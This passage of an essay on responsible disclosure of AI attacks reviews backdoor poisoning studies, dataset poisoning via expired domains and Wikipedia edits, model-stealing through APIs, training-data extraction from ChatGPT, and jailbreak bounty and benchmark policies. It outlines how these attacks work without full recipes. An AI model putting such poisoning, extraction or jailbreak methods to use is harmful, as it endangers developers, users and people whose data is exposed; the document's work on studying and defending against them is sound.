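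Peinemann and colleagues refer readers to Lent and colleagues for a fuller discussion of the advantages. The reference only partly fits, because although Lent and colleagues favour sharing code "where appropriate", their main complaint is that researchers in this area neglect harm. They ask authors to explain how others could misuse their work and to provide workable defences for the most vulnerable cases, and Peinemann and colleagues do neither.

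### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute, with academic colleagues, released the best-known recent test of the case for publication, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They studied how much poisoned text an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a large language model.

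Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone with a website can therefore publish text that a developer may collect. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need to supply more of it to attack a larger model.

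To test the assumption, Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. To separate the effect of model size from the effect of data, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

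The backdoor was simple and fairly harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, such as gibberish. They compared each model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

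The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the 13-billion-parameter models.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. In an earlier experiment, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text. To reach that share, an attacker would need roughly 7,000 documents of the same length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

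Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, although further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The researchers also tested fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, on one of Meta's Llama models and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

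Souly and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. They tried only simple behaviours, and their largest model was small compared with commercial systems. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), their study makes poisoning a more plausible threat but does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

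### Testing its reasons for publication

Souly and colleagues recognised that their paper could make malicious actors more likely to try poisoning. Of the statements discussed here, theirs comes closest to weighing the risks of publishing against the benefits, because they give separate reasons for expecting little harm and some benefit, and a reader can dispute each one.

As a reason to expect little harm, they pointed out that their attack was incomplete because they had not shown that the backdoor survives later training. They describe earlier findings on whether it would survive as inconclusive. This gap is a real obstacle for an imitator, but only until someone runs the test.

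They also argued that other researchers had already published the attack and made the case that poisoning the web is practical. According to a 2023 estimate, someone who edited Wikipedia at the right moments might poison about 0.27% of a common training dataset. This is well above the 0.1% in the earlier experiment, so a determined attacker could arguably have poisoned a model before the new study appeared. But if the new result doesn't help attackers, it is hard to see why it should alarm defenders. The result probably matters most for attackers with few resources, who could never have poisoned 0.1% of a dataset but could manage a few hundred web pages.

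The researchers' last reassurance was that they released no code or data. By the definition of a working attack, this puts the study closer to withholding than to full publication. But withholding them gives little protection, because the poisoned documents were very simple to make. Anthropic's post about the study explains the method in a few lines that a novice programmer could follow. Getting such documents into a developer's training data is the difficult part, and the code would not have helped with that.

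Souly and colleagues' main argument for publishing was that poisoning favours the defender. An attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model, so drawing attention to the threat helps the developer. This is true for a developer that keeps its data and can find a few hundred bad documents among many millions, but not for a company that downloads a finished model and never sees the data. Souly and colleagues also mention another team's attack that teaches a model a response that never appears in the training text, so filtering the data may not be enough. It was also already too late to filter the data for models trained before October 2025.

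They also said that defenders should not be "caught unaware of attacks they thought were impossible". This is their most convincing reason. A developer that believed in the percentage rule might sensibly have ignored small-scale poisoning, and might have worried less as its models grew. The study showed that this belief was wrong for the models tested, and it could do so without publishing any code. The people who assemble and share the datasets that many models learn from also needed to know.

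Anthropic also argued that attackers struggle mainly to get their material into a training set at all, and that the exact number of documents matters less. It noted that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. A longer page may not be enough, however. Souly and colleagues suspected that poisoned text has to appear in a certain number of separate training steps, and whether text from one very long page would do so depends on how the developer splits and shuffles its data. Anthropic is probably right that access is the larger obstacle, but the study did not measure it.

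The risk of imitation soon became real. In January 2026 a group of industry insiders launched Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website operators to add links that feed poisoned data to the programs that collect text for AI companies. The Register, which broke the story, reported that the study inspired the campaign (reposted by Briefly as *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*). Red Hot Cyber also describes the idea as largely based on Anthropic's research and reports that five people are involved. Futurism treated the possible damage as theoretical and dependent on the campaign growing large enough.

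The Poison Fountain campaign is some evidence that publication encouraged people to attempt poisoning, as Souly and colleagues had feared, but poor evidence that the paper gave them the ability to do it. Its organisers want to make models worse in general, partly by feeding them faulty code. The backdoored models in the study behaved normally except after the trigger, when they produced gibberish, so the result gives no reason to think that 250 bad pages would damage a model's ordinary work. The headline number seems to have encouraged the organisers, and any version of the paper would have had to include it.

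## The case for warning those affected first

A working attack helps defenders only if they can act on it before attackers do. Supporters of coordinated disclosure therefore want researchers to warn those affected privately before publishing, and researchers who do usually mention it in the paper. Two of the three teams discussed below waited 90 days, which they describe as standard. Shorter waits may become normal as software embargoes shrink.

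Suppose researchers find an attack that works on one company's chatbot, and the company needs three weeks to change its servers to block it. If the researchers publish at once, anyone who reads the paper has three weeks to use the attack. Waiting for the fix also has a downside, because customers go on trusting a flawed system and someone less scrupulous may find the same flaw. But when few people know of the flaw and a fix is on its way, waiting usually does less harm than publishing early.

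Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who took part in all three cases below, accepts this reasoning only for flaws that someone can repair. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) argues for going public quickly when waiting would repair nothing. Even after a fix, Carlini wants to publish if the flaw is one example of a wider class. In one of Carlini's early projects, over half of the browser extensions examined were open to attack. The developers repaired those flaws before the paper came out, but other programmers could learn to avoid the same mistakes only by reading about them.

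### Training data from expired domains

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some of these addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed. Whoever buys such a domain can change the images that later users receive. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. Earlier work suggested that this was enough for some kinds of poisoning. The researchers also found that well-timed edits to Wikipedia could enter the snapshots that developers train on, even if an editor removed them soon afterwards.

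The team warned the maintainers of all ten datasets in the study and told researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, about the second attack. The team probably waited months before publishing, since it looked up the expired domains in May and August 2022 and released the paper in February 2023.

Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the image changes. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets did so. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check the hashes to the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they observed. According to Carlini, the maintainers acted before the attack became public.

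Hashes were an imperfect fix. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A user who rejects every changed image therefore loses more than 60% of those still online, though many had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Three large datasets released after the paper had no hashes at all, so neither the private warnings nor the publication reached everyone who builds such datasets. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the second flaw, but the paper describes the remedies, such as taking snapshots in random order, only as things Wikipedia could do.

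The published paper names the datasets, estimates how much of each an attacker could buy for a given sum, and explains why the Wikipedia attack works. Waiting to publish it meant that people kept downloading vulnerable datasets without knowing the risk. The team bought a few of the expired domains to monitor traffic, without altering any images, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. But they also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks and found none. If nobody was exploiting the flaw, delaying publication for a few months while maintainers computed hashes was probably justified.

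### Part of a production language model

Customers usually reach a commercial language model through an API, which lets their software send text to the company's servers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider who sent enough queries through some of these APIs could work out the weights of the model's last layer and the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its overall size. For two older OpenAI models, copying the layer cost less than $20. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences, but nobody had previously extracted precise information about the inside of a commercial model of this type.

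The team gave its timeline in a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial systems. They tested it in November, and in December they warned every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also warned several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked there. After the 90 days Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out the same month.

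Besides receiving the researchers' report, OpenAI gave them permission before they attacked its models and confirmed that their answers were right. The researchers then deleted the data. They could not have checked their results without OpenAI's help, because the true figures were secret. Early contact with a company can therefore make a paper more accurate as well as safer.

Both companies restricted queries that combined two particular API features, which made the attack considerably more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless published the whole method, with versions designed for interfaces more restrictive than any they knew of. They withheld the widths of two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request and chose not to extract the full last layer of those models, but they published the widths of older models that OpenAI had since retired.

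Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found essentially the same attack, and Carlini recalls that they published it the following week, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their paper estimates the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the kind of figure the first team had withheld. Their measurements suggested a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data would push the measurement upwards. OpenAI's request therefore kept a confirmed figure out of print, but anyone interested had a plausible estimate within days.

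In their impact statement, Carlini and colleagues cite the rediscovery as a reason to publish, since malicious actors could also have found such a simple attack. The rediscovery is good evidence for this because the weakness follows from basic linear algebra and the standard design of language models. It also shows that the embargo was fragile. Finlayson and colleagues collected their data from GPT-3.5 Turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024, before OpenAI's fix. If they had finished a month earlier, they could have published while the attack still worked at its original price, and the first team's delay would not have protected anyone.

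The second team, Finlayson and colleagues, also disagreed about whether there was anything to fix. They preferred to see the leak as a feature, because customers could use it to detect whether a company had quietly changed its model or was passing off someone else's as its own. They thought these benefits outweighed the harm to providers and saw no need for companies to change their APIs. Their paper even weakens a defence that OpenAI seemed to be relying on, the high cost of the remaining attack, by describing a way to make much of it cheaper after an expensive first stage. Coordinated disclosure assumes that the finder and the owner agree on what counts as harm, but here two groups of finders disagreed.

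### Training data from ChatGPT

In the third case, most of the people at risk did not receive the warning. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that an odd request could make ChatGPT stop responding as usual and repeat passages from its training data word for word. For about $200, they recovered more than ten thousand examples. The output sometimes included personal information, such as a real email address and phone number.

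According to the researchers' blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, one of them noticed ChatGPT's strange behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. The team realised on 31 July that the output was training data, and sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August. They published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also sent early drafts to the creators of the publicly available models in the study, on which older attack methods had been enough.

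This embargo did not keep the flaw completely secret either. In early August, several other people noticed the same odd behaviour, and at least one described it on Twitter. Like the team at first, they did not realise that the model was reproducing its training data. An attacker who read those posts closely could have made the connection while OpenAI was still working on a fix, or before it had heard from the researchers. This risk supports USENIX Security's advice to report a flaw immediately after finding it, although a company can do more with a report that explains what is going wrong.

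OpenAI blocked the attack, and ChatGPT refused when the news site 404 Media tried it for the article *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. Nasr and colleagues judged that the method was now safe to publish, and published it in full.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes an exploit, which is one way of taking advantage of a weakness, from the weakness itself, and so does not treat blocking the exploit as a complete repair. A filter can stop the exploit by rejecting a certain kind of request, but the model still holds its memorised text, and another request may bring it out. Later work supports this. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two such attacks, where the 2023 version had one.

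The 90 days therefore gave OpenAI time to block one way of extracting the data, but did nothing for the people whose details the model had memorised, who could hardly have been warned individually. Those people probably gained more from publication, because other companies could learn from it that they should not train models on private information without much stronger safeguards.

### When nobody will take the report

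All three teams included researchers at Google DeepMind, and one author of the model-stealing paper worked at OpenAI, so they knew whom to contact and could expect a reply. The main objection to coordinated disclosure is that most people who find flaws lack such contacts. This also happens outside machine learning. Carlini mentions keeping a flaw in Malaysia's immigration system to himself for months because he had no one to report it to.

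Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, measured how many AI vendors lack a public way to report flaws. They compiled a list of 264 vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They then searched for each vendor's reporting policy on its website, on the main platforms that handle such reports, and through search engines. They found neither a policy nor a security email address for 96 vendors (36%). They may have missed a few policies or addresses, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

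Of the other 168 vendors, 48 (18% of the full 264) mentioned flaws specific to AI. Model providers did best, with about half mentioning AI and only 8% having no channel. Among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

The study's figures on particular flaws are shares of something much smaller. Piao and colleagues went through the policies that mention AI and counted how often each kind of flaw appeared as eligible or ineligible. These are some of the results:

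| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model extraction (stealing a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (smuggling instructions into text a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |

The acceptance rates of 90% for model extraction and 27% for jailbreaks are thus based on ten and eleven mentions, respectively. Only nine of the 264 vendors explicitly accept reports of model extraction, so the 90% does not apply to AI vendors as a whole. Most vendors say nothing either way, which does not always mean they would refuse a report. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has fixed some AI flaws even though its policy does not mention them. The count has no separate category for backdoors, so someone who finds one has to hope that a vendor will treat it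 as data poisoning or a supply-chain problem.

Although the numbers are small, vendors appear much more willing to accept reports of model stealing than of jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues think vendors welcome reports of model stealing because it threatens their intellectual property. The vendors' stated reasons for treating jailbreaks differently are partly technical. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI says such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" and so do not suit a programme that pays for individual bugs.

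OpenAI's point is reasonable for a company that would otherwise have to pay for every rude answer someone coaxes out of a chatbot. Google's point about sessions is weaker when the session produces help with a weapon or a cyberattack, because the victims are then people other than the user. Neither argument justifies refusing to hear about a serious jailbreak. Some vendors accept this and offer an unpaid way to report problems. Piao and colleagues count eight, including OpenAI, that exclude AI problems from their main programme but let people report them by form or email.

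Even someone who has a channel for reporting a flaw may not know which company to tell. Many products run on another company's model, often without the vendor disclosing it, and a flaw in the product may come from that model. Piao and colleagues want product vendors either to pass such reports on or to disclose which model they use. They also describe an earlier team that told several companies about a flaw in their language systems, received little response, and saw most of them leave it unfixed.

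If a vendor doesn't respond, the finder can still follow coordinated disclosure by setting a publication date and keeping to it, as CERT/CC does. But if nobody is working on a fix, the embargo only postpones the harm, and the argument for waiting is much weaker.

### Bug bounties and confidentiality

Some companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Piao and colleagues found that 40% of AI vendors run one. A bounty gives someone who finds a flaw a place to report it and a reason to do so, but its terms may prevent them from ever publishing.

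Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make this complaint about jailbreaks in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper has found serious jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. They openly argue for reform in the August 2026 essay, but they quote the companies' terms.

According to the essay, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that route is a bounty programme whose participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from discussing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's covers "All prompts, completions,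 findings, and communications". As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, neither agreement lapses when the company fixes the flaw.

An author who signs such a contract can no longer set a date for publication, so the company loses a reason to hurry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and the contracts leave it unclear whether a finder who has told one company may warn another. A government agency may not hear about the jailbreak either. People who refuse these terms can only keep quiet or, as many do, post their jailbreaks on social media.

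Companies have a serious reason for secrecy, as the essay concedes, because publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed may help someone who wants to build a weapon. That risk justifies an embargo. Whether it also justifies silence about "resolved" findings depends on how complete the fix is. If a company has blocked one phrasing but left the weakness in place, as the ChatGPT case suggests is common, even an old jailbreak could show attackers where to look. That is a reason to withhold the exact prompts, but it does not explain why a researcher should be unable to say, a year later, that a model had a serious flaw and that its developer took four months to fix it.

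OpenAI's bounty terms give it a veto over disclosure, but it does not always allow other vendors the same veto when it finds flaws in their software. Under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, it may in some circumstances inform response teams, government agencies or the public without the vendor's consent. The two cases are not identical, because ordinary software flaws are easier to repair than jailbreaks, but OpenAI still accepts in this policy that a vendor should not always be able to veto disclosure.

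Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the severity of the jailbreaks they receive, often by criteria they do not publish. A grade can determine how much a finder earns and how urgently the developer fixes the flaw. Developers have an incentive to grade low because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many of these companies, finds that they dispute its assessments and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Without published figures, outsiders cannot tell how often this incentive distorts a grade.

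Reporting to other companies went worse. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google prefers to take reports through its products, arguing that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried its reporting tools and found no way to describe a method of attack rather than a single bad answer. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole family of jailbreaks using a few examples.

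The two sides may be talking about different things. Google is probably right that no one knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave are probably right that a company can usually stop a particular one, which is enough for a reporting channel to be useful.

The essay also suggests that companies ignore reports because they fear liability, since a written record of a danger could later help someone sue them for negligence. As evidence of this fear, it cites OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI later withdrew its support for the bill. The testimony makes the motive plausible but does not show that any company left a report unanswered because of it, since a company with too few staff to handle reports might also fail to reply.

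### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic did open a better disclosure channel, apparently under pressure. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government cut off access to the company's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in June 2026, reportedly because of an alleged jailbreak that made it help with a narrow range of cyberattacks. Anthropic then set up a disclosure programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA. Participants can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

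These terms are close to the usual terms of coordinated disclosure, and they show that a leading developer considers such terms workable for at least some jailbreaks. Anthropic also published a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for grading the severity of cyber jailbreaks. This partly answers the complaint about secret criteria, although a company that applies it to its own model is still grading itself.

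Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure, not the size of the risk, explains why Anthropic is open about cyberattacks and secretive about weapons. The timing supports them, but there is another possible explanation. Defenders who learn of a new kind of cyberattack can often patch the software it targets, but nobody can patch a population against a pathogen, so a company might reasonably be slower to let people discuss biological jailbreaks. That would justify a longer embargo or a less detailed publication, but hardly a permanent ban on mentioning them.

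### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like a clearinghouse outside the companies to handle jailbreak reports, much as CERT/CC handles reports of software vulnerabilities. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would check the researcher's identity, ask specialists whether the model's output was dangerous, and grade it on a scale drawn up with all the leading developers. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable attempt at a fix. Afterwards the researcher could publish with credit and collect a company-funded reward. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long its developer took to fix them.

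This would address most of the complaints in the essay. No single company could suppress a finding or downgrade its severity, and a finder would no longer need personal contacts at five companies. The published statistics might be the most useful part, since policymakers currently have little information beyond what developers choose to tell them.

The proposal has weaknesses. A body that depends on the companies for its rewards may hesitate to embarrass them. It would also hold many dangerous, working attacks in one place, making it an obvious target for theft. Joining would be voluntary unless a law required it, and the companies that now ignore emailed reports seem the least likely to join. The body also could not do much about open-weight models.

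An early system for coordinating these warnings already exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. Vendors already know CERT/CC, but the tool works only if developers choose to respond. CERT/CC has mainly handled software bugs, so it may need outside help to judge whether a chatbot's chemistry is correct.

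In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading criteria, let an independent expert hear appeals, and accept reports all year instead of in short contests. They would keep NDAs but let researchers warn governments and other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. The full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential. This is stricter than the ChatGPT case, where the researchers published everything once the embargo ended.

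### Safe harbor

Researchers may also hesitate to report a jailbreak because doing so can mean admitting that they broke the developer's rules. Usage policies generally forbid attempts to obtain harmful output, and the company could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. A safe harbor is a company's promise not to take either step against someone who tests in good faith.

Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the 48 policies that mention AI and 18% of the 120 others. That comes to roughly 54 companies, or about a fifth of the 264 vendors in the study. Even these promises may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, which leaves it unclear whether the programmes' protections apply.

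Piao and colleagues note that other researchers have called for legal protection, standard reporting forms, and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. To be useful to researchers who publish attacks, a safe harbor would have to name the kinds of testing it covers, including jailbreaks, and protect researchers' accounts as well as shield them from lawsuits. It should also still apply if they publish after the embargo, because a promise that ends when the paper appears would have much the same effect as an NDA. In return, companies can fairly ask testers, for example, to leave other customers' data alone and report promptly.

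The model-stealing team avoided this problem by getting OpenAI's permission in advance. It attacked only OpenAI's models because it did not have permission to attack any other company's production models. Project-by-project permission protects researchers but lets a company decide which of its products outsiders may examine. A standing safe harbor would remove that choice for anything the company already sells to the public.

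### Whether embargoes can last

An embargo protects people only while nobody else finds the flaw. In April 2026 the subscribers of oss-security, a public mailing list about the security of open-source software, debated whether AI tools had made it unrealistic to assume that nobody else would. Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, described a constant stream of reports from people using language models to search for flaws. Stanley worried that the companies behind these models would train them on users' conversations, so that one person's discovery would reach the next person who asked. Stanley was tempted to treat any flaw found this way as easy for others to find, and to stop embargoing such flaws.

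Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, agreed but gave a simpler explanation. A model that finds a bug for an honest researcher can also find it for a criminal who asks a similar question, whether or not anything leaks through training. Bachmeyer concluded that people should treat such flaws as already public, and also warned against using online models to write the fix, because a service full of unpublished flaws would be very attractive to attackers.

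Dahlman (2026), in the same thread, defended embargoes. The lists in question allow embargoes of at most 14 days, and training a new model takes much longer, so leakage through training was not the main danger. More importantly, flaws differ in how much they cost to find. A flaw found by running a small free model on a home computer is probably within everyone's reach, but one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing may not be. Dahlman also thought that AI had made flaws easier to find without making them as much easier to fix. Dropping embargoes would then turn every report into an emergency for maintainers who already had too many.

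Dahlman's distinction is more useful to researchers writing attack papers, because they can usually estimate what their attack cost and how much skill it took. By that test, some of the flaws in this section are unlikely to stay secret. One of the two essayists helped find tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, publicly known techniques. An embargo on any one of these jailbreaks would probably keep it from very few determined people. A longer embargo makes more sense for an attack that needs months of specialist work and expensive experiments.

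Bachmeyer's warning still applies to the length of that wait. People working without any reported help from AI rediscovered the model-stealing attack during a 90-day embargo, and others came across the ChatGPT behaviour by chance before OpenAI had received its report. AI tools should make such independent discoveries more common, which is why Google and Anthropic are shortening their deadlines for software. Deadlines for models are harder to shorten, because a filter may take days but retraining can take months. An author whose attack calls for retraining may have to choose between setting a deadline the model's owner cannot meet and waiting so long that someone else is likely to publish the attack first.

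## The case for withholding the working parts

In a partial release, authors publish on time but leave out the code, prompts or other material that someone would need to exploit the flaw. The paper still reports what the flaw is, which models have it and how much harm it could do. Coordinated disclosure usually ends with a complete paper once the embargo is over, but a partial release may keep some material private for good, so authors can also use it for flaws that nobody can fix.

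Supporters of withholding argue that most readers of an attack paper don't need the attack itself. Suppose researchers find a jailbreak that makes a popular open-weight model give dangerous instructions in response to 80 of 100 test requests. A hospital considering the model needs to know that figure, what kinds of request the researchers tried, and perhaps whether an extra filter helped. It doesn't need the wording of the jailbreak. The model's developer does, but the researchers can send it privately. The others who would want the wording are attackers and other researchers, who have good reasons to want it.

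The same goes for a stealthy backdoor, since owners can look for one without a recipe for planting it.

### What authors can hold back

An author can publish some parts of a working attack and withhold others. Each omission makes the attack harder to copy, but it also hinders other researchers.

| Withheld part | What a copier has to do | What other researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Write a program from the description | The chance to find mistakes in the experiments |
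| Prompts | Write new ones and test them | An exact repeat of the experiment |
| Poisoned data | Make new poisoned examples | Real examples for testing detection tools |
| Model weights | Train the model again | A backdoored or attacking model to examine |
| Algorithmic detail | Find the missing steps by trial and error | Possibly any way of repeating the work |

Some omissions protect very little, as with the poisoned data in the 250-document study. An omission can also be pointless if something else in the release can replace what was withheld. For example, if an author withholds the prompts but publishes the program that writes them, someone copying the attack can run the program to get prompts.

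Algorithmic detail differs from the other parts because it is part of the explanation, and conferences accept missing code more readily than a missing explanation. Companies that publish without going through a conference can leave out more. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December 2026, they did not name the algorithms.

### How others can still check the claim

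Readers who cannot see the attack have to take the result on trust unless someone else has checked it. The company that owns the model can try the attack and confirm that it works. Conference reviewers can examine the material in confidence, as USENIX Security's 2027 rules encourage, and an outside auditor can inspect stored records. Researchers can also share the material only with approved people, which is called gated release.

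Biosecurity has a working example of gated release. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft's Eric Horvitz published a study in *Science* showing that AI protein-design tools could produce dangerous sequences that slip past the screening software DNA suppliers use. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team then shared its data and methods in tiers based on hazard, starting with low-risk summaries. Researchers who want access apply to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, and give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, *Science* took part in the decision to withhold material.

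Having a nonprofit committee review requests for the withheld material is better than having the authors promise to share it on request. The nonprofit's reputation doesn't depend on the paper, so it has less reason to turn away a critic, and it can keep answering requests after the authors have changed jobs. But the committee can judge applicants only by what they say about themselves, and each approved request creates another copy that could leak.

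Jailbreak researchers could use a similar body. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose might serve as one, since it would already hold the attacks and employ people able to judge them.

### The MLCommons rules

MLCommons, a consortium that runs standard tests of AI systems, has written detailed rules for partial release. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) presents them alongside a test of how well eight open-weight models withstand known jailbreaks.

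Under the rules, decisions about what to release should take into account how severe the harm could be, whether the attack also works on other models, how easily someone could use it on a large scale, whether the weakness can be patched, and what downstream consequences it could have. Authors should also ask whether a piece of information merely documents the weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

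Maple and colleagues give no weights or thresholds for these criteria, so two careful people could apply them to the same attack and disagree. But they do favor caution. They treat every release decision as irreversible, because nobody can take back published results, and judge material by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm.

Maple and colleagues also considered each type of harmful content separately. They asked how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it could be reversed, whether the content had a lawful use, and how skilled the likely attackers were. They also asked whether attackers mainly lack information or material resources. This question is especially useful to authors because withholding a method does the most good when attackers mainly lack information. Maple and colleagues think this is true of weapons of mass destruction, and they expect never to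 publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models for that category.

The benchmark's public results include an overall grade for each model and pooled results for each type of harm and each broad category of attack. MLCommons also publishes its scoring rules and their error rates. It withholds the prompts, the reusable templates, the code, the detailed settings and even the names of the specific attacks it used.

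MLCommons took these attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a patient attacker could find many of them elsewhere. The full release would have added a tested, ready-to-run collection with a record of which attacks worked against which models. That would save an attacker a lot of trial and error, which is a good reason to withhold the collection even though many of the attacks are public.

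Publishing a benchmark's prompts can also make its scores less meaningful, even if no attacker uses them. If MLCommons published its prompts, developers could train their models to refuse those particular prompts, and the models could score well without being any safer. Maple and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier benchmark, JailbreakBench, which requires open release for submission so that others can reproduce the results.

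When MLCommons released an earlier version in 2025, it gave the risk of malicious use as its only reason for keeping the attacks secret, and said it was following cybersecurity norms. But those norms vary. CERT/CC left working attacks out of its announcements, but many researchers publish everything once an embargo ends.

MLCommons does not publish how each model did on each type of harm, because its automated scoring is still too unreliable. The scoring system passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. Child-safety specialists favoured publishing more in their category, because results for individual models would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. MLCommons expects to publish those results once it can give margins of error.

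MLCommons stores the attacks, prompts, responses, human ratings and scores, and offers authorised auditors and researchers controlled access to them. The rules also suggest confidential appendices, secure repositories, third-party checks and dated submissions. A dated submission lets researchers prove later that they found an attack first, so they need not publish it to get credit.

So far, one unnamed member organisation has used this access to review the attack code. The rules do not specify how an outsider can apply or who decides. Researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia helped write the paper, and one of Google's models is among the eight that MLCommons tested. A review by someone outside the consortium would therefore be more convincing.

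### Three release decisions from 2026

MLCommons had a working group and outside experts to consult. Most authors decide alone, and three jailbreak papers from 2026 show how much their decisions can differ.

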